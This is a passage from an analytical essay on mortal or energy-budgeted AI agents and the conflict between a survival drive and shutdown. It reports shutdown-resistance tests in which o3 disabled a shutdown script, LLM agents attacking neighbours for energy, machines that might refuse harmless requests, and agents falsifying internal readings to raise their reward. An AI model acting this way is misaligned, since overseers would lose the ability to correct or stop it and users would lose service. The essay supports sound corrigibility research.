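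This complicates the hope that mortality will lead agents to build rich models of the world. Ring and Orseau agree that a survival agent benefits from understanding its surroundings if it can explore them safely. But when exploring is risky and a safe routine is available, the agent has a reason to keep to the routine.

### The conflict with shutdown

The main objection to making agents mortal and giving them a stake in staying alive is that they would have a reason to prevent their designers from switching them off. Designers need to be able to do this when an agent is faulty.

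Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents will tend to protect themselves even if nobody gives them a survival drive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises his argument that an efficient agent with almost any goal will also try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on during the game, because it can't win if it is off. That reason disappears when the game is over, or when another program can play just as well. A reward for survival gives the program a reason to stay on even in those cases.

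Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that agents may pursue self-preservation against human interests even if nobody specified it as a goal. They recommend developing systems that explain the world instead of acting in it. If they are right, deliberately building in a survival drive adds to a danger that designers should try to reduce.

Language models have already interfered with shutdown in tests. Chin describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which models worked through a series of mathematics problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied under the same conditions. Chin attributes such resistance to the pursuit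 of the task, not to a survival instinct. This explanation fits most of the results, since a shutdown would have left problems unsolved. But Palisade also found that models resisted more when they learned they would never run again, which fits it less well.

Heylighen, unlike Omohundro, argues that a language model has no survival drive, because it does nothing to maintain itself. It would stop if the power failed, and its electricity supply plays no part in its decisions. He also denies that a battery would make a robot vulnerable in the way an organism is, because an organism must constantly rebuild itself. Palisade's results suggest that such models may still act to stay in operation, whatever their motive. But if Heylighen is right that they lack a survival drive, the objection to building one in becomes stronger, because he says its absence is the reason not to fear that AI systems will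 try to dominate people.

Resistance to shutdown is one danger. *Interoceptive machine framework*, which proposes internal monitoring for assistive machines, warns of another, that such a machine may put its own stability before its user. It could end a session early when under strain, or become reluctant to do strenuous tasks. A robot that helps people out of chairs, for example, might learn to avoid heavier people. The review also warns that strong signals of risk could make machines too cautious, so that they refuse harmless requests or keep putting off decisions.

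### Language models with an energy budget

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents gathering food on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while finding a food source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The models could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

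When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared without being told to. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They repeated this test with one extra sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

In another test, a single agent had instructions to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was sometimes safe and sometimes led through poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill the agent. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model attacked its neighbour or followed the instruction to go north.

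| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went north, safe route | Went north, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

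Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models learned survival habits from training on human text. However, some models helped others instead of attacking them. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of runs, which reduced its own chance of survival.

The percentages are uncertain because they appear to come from only six runs per condition. All of them are multiples of one-sixth, and the published averages and spreads match that number of runs. With six runs, GPT-4o would have attacked in five with the ordinary prompt and in one with the game prompt. A difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. The drop from 100% to 33% in the poison test is about as uncertain for any one model, though three models showed it.

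The prompt also encouraged the behaviour. The researchers told the model that killing another agent was a way to get energy, and at every step they asked it whom it wanted to attack. In the two-agent test, they gave it nothing else to achieve. However, they found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder words.

They take GPT-4o's response to the game prompt as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But a model that was continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggested would be expected to respond the same way, and one sentence might not remove a real instinct. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, similarly attributes models' resistance to shutdown in other experiments to a pattern learned from human writing. Imitation explains the attacks better than Chin's account does, because these agents had no task to protect.

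In the poison test, an agent that cared only about the treasure might also refuse the poisoned route if it expected to die before reaching the treasure. The models that took that route advanced about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they got there.

The table doesn't support Masumori and Ikegami's warning that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, always followed the instruction to go north.

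The study does show a further difficulty with energy budgets, which is that other agents become a source of energy when it is scarce. In the earlier illustration, a neighbour with 20 units would be worth as much as five steps of foraging. Masumori and Ikegami hope that survival pressure will make cooperation worthwhile, because a society can give resources to agents that respect its values. This requires that nobody can take the resources by force.

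### Upkeep without resistance

Christov-Moore and colleagues think that mortal agents could come to care for others. An agent whose options depend on other agents has a reason to keep them healthy and capable, and it may begin to treat reliable partners as part of itself. But this reason lasts only as long as the others are useful to it. An owner about to switch the agent off threatens all its options, so the care needed at that moment must have a basis other than the agent's own empowerment.

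Another reply is to limit the reward for survival. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 1 for every step it stays in operation. At γ = 0.99, permanent shutdown would lose it a discounted total of 100. If its reward is instead homeostatic, with a drive that never exceeds 1, the totals for an always-full and an always-flat battery differ by only 1. Even if shutdown counts as a flat battery, a reliable penalty of 2 for resisting it would outweigh the survival motive. The same penalty would not deter the robot with the per-step reward. But the bound does not limit the task reward that the robot would lose by stopping, so Omohundro's argument still applies.

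*Interoceptive machine framework* recommends bounding internal drives too, and also keeping the variables that monitor the machine's condition from becoming targets of its reward. Its own formulas don't always follow this advice. One of them subtracts a cost for poor internal condition from the task reward:

r = r_task − λ × c

Here c is the penalty and λ is its weight. An agent that learns from this reward can increase it by falsifying the readings used to calculate c. Because the penalty is only subtracted, a large enough task reward can also make up for severe internal instability, although the review suggests that the formula may prevent this. With λ = 1 and c = 5, a task reward of 6 is enough. A fixed rule, such as returning to the dock whenever the battery falls below 20%, would set a limit that task reward couldn't override.

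The review also describes using the monitored variables to change how boldly the agent acts, rather than to reward it. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the value it expects from the action and τ is a "temperature" that depends on its condition. If it has two actions, with values of 1 and 0, it picks the better one 73% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.25. A robot that lowered τ as its battery ran down would take fewer chances.

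Such a robot gets no reward for a high reading in itself, but it also gets no internal reward for charging. Either someone programs the trips to the dock, or the robot learns from its task reward that a flat battery stops it cleaning. In the second case it has again learned a reason to stay in operation. And if a fixed rule sends it to the dock when finishing a room would earn more reward, it may gain by falsifying the gauge.

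Mao argues that an agent should place no value on its own continuation. Let s and s′ be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running, let G measure how far its goal has been achieved, and let U be its utility. Mao calls the agent existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The agent then values staying in operation only as much as doing so helps its goal. If three rooms are still dirty and no other robot is available, the cleaning robot values staying on as much as it values getting those three rooms clean. If a replacement would do the work equally well, it places no value on staying on. Mao accepts that such an agent may still preserve itself when this serves its goal, so the definition excludes a survival drive but not the self-preservation Omohundro predicted.

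Mao therefore adds a constraint that stops the agent from treating its own existence as a variable in its plans. Taken literally, this would also stop a robot from planning to recharge. In Mao's experiments, training a model on 500 artificial texts made its writing more accepting of an ending. Mao did not test whether the model would let anyone shut it down.

A more targeted design makes the agent indifferent to interruption by a person but still motivated to keep its battery charged. Chin cites work on this by Laurent Orseau, one of the inventors of the delusion box, and Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong has proposed compensating the agent for the return it loses when a person switches it off. If it expects a return of 60 from carrying on, it receives a credit of 60 at shutdown. Shutdown is then worth as much as continuing, so the agent has no reason to prevent it or bring it about. A flat battery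 brings no credit, so the agent still has a reason to charge.

The credit has to match what the robot would have earned. If it is too high, the robot has a reason to get itself switched off. If the robot can trigger the credit without stopping, it has another way to tamper. A robot that is indifferent to being switched off also has no reason to keep the switch working. Chin recommends shutdown mechanisms that work even if the agent doesn't agree that it should stop, and people would have to maintain them.
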